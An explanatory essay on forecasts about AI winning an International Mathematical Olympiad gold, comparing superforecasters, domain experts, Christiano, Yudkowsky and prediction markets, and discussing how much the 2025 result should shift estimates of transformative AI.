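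The user made the bet because they thought language models already had good mathematical intuition but lacked a good way to search. At the time, models wrote out one line of reasoning from start to finish, and if it failed, they started over from scratch. The user reasoned that combining a search like AlphaZero's with a proof checker should let a model improve by practising on its own.

This is close to how AlphaProof works, and after the 2024 silver the user said they had expected it. The systems that reached gold a year later wrote their proofs in prose and used no proof checker during the contest. They did use parallel attempts and much longer reasoning, so the user was right that more search would help, but the method the user expected did not produce the gold.

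The two sides also disagreed about what a gold would mean. The user believed that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would have no other fundamental advantage left. Several commenters replied that a skill that requires general intelligence in people may not require it in a machine, as chess and Go had shown. One commenter put the chance of a gold by 2026 at 30–35% even for an AI that had not trained on past contest problems. Others called that condition unreasonable because students prepare by solving hundreds of past problems.

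### Superforecasters, experts and Alexander Wei

The largest organised set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were specialists in fields such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting many kinds of events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

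Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
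| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the Olympiad result surprised them most. The experts' 8.6% was close to Christiano's 8%, so his forecast was fairly typical of informed opinion in 2022. Yudkowsky's forecast was unusual, though less so among the readers of his bet.

These forecasts can be compared by scoring them in bits. A forecaster who gives probability p to something that happens receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, and the forecaster with the smaller penalty leads by the difference.

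| Forecast | Probability of gold | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Manifold, after early trading, 2022 | 40% | 1.3 |
| Manifold, just before the result, 2025 | 45% | 1.2 |

The questions had slightly different rules, so small differences in the table mean little. But the superforecasters scored nearly two bits worse than the experts on this one question, a gap about twice as large as Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano.

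In the same tournament, experts forecast climate technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air was also further off. Experts in both AI and climate technology were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

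Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI project that reached gold, had also been too pessimistic. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), which reproduces Wei's announcement, his doctoral adviser Jacob Steinhardt asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters commissioned by Steinhardt expected about 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt himself found hard to believe.

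Wei's forecast was about the MATH benchmark, whose problems are much easier than the Olympiad's, so he was presumably even more doubtful about a gold medal. He told Sequoia Capital that when Brown asked him about it in his first week at OpenAI, he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely", though he went on to help achieve it.

### How much one result should change

In February 2022, Christiano wrote that an Olympiad gold for AI would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. (Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) A gold would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more powerful within a very short time, from 30% to about 50%.

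These numbers imply how strong he thought the evidence would be. Going from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a factor of two, or one bit. They also imply what he should have concluded from the absence of a gold. If x is his probability of transformative AI by 2040 in that case, his probabilities have to average out:

0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x = 0.25, so x ≈ 0.237.

Four years without a gold would have lowered his estimate by little more than one percentage point, while a gold would have raised it by much more. The possible gains and losses from the bet were similarly uneven.

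Christiano said that a gold in only some of the years, without a solution to the hardest problem, would shift his estimates in the same direction but by less. That is what happened in 2025. He also said that a silver or bronze medal would not change his estimates, because he considered it much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

But the 2022 numbers were out of date by the time of the result. In a 2023 discussion of the Vassar bet, Christiano wrote that a gold that year would make him expect transformative AI well before 2030. By 2025, people had also seen years of progress in language models. Mowshowitz observed after the result that many people already gave transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by dates like 2029, so the update Christiano had promised to his 2040 forecast no longer seemed large.

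People still disagreed about whether the gold was surprising. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Cole Wyeth said that the headline result was obviously going to happen and was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker replied that it matters when something happens and who does it, and that the market probability had been about 40% just beforehand. Baker had expected Google DeepMind to win gold first. Another participant noted that many forecasts had not distinguished a system like AlphaProof from a language model writing prose. Someone who was 80% confident of a gold through Lean should still have been surprised by one won in natural language.

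The result is less informative about the original dispute, which was whether progress is sudden or gradual. Someone who believes in gradual progress can point out that the best scores rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Wei described a similar progression in the time strong human solvers need for the problems on successive benchmarks, which rose from about 0.1 minutes to 1, then 10, and then about 100 for the Olympiad. Someone who believes in sudden jumps can reply that most public models scored under 5% on the US olympiad in March 2025, four months before two language models won gold. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither man had predicted either series.

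Christiano had warned about this when he made the bet. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had no real trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, whereas his claims about smooth progress concerned areas with many competitors and a lot of money at stake. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

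The way they chose the question weakens the evidence further. Out of many predictions they had discussed, Yudkowsky picked the one of Christiano's that he disagreed with most. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano called this adverse selection and thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own area. If so, the outcome partly reflects a weak spot in one forecaster's judgement. But he did not think this was the main explanation, because public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had already been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

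Yudkowsky's position is best supported on a narrower point, which is that, in Christiano's words, "the future is hard to predict". Christiano had written that a gold would be some evidence for this view and that his own error bars were too narrow. Superforecasters, AI experts, the leader of the winning project and traders in July 2025 all gave the event less than an even chance. But Yudkowsky did too, at 16%, and believing that the future is hard to predict doesn't help anyone work out which surprises to expect.

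Even across the 38 resolved questions, the tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks to humanity. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
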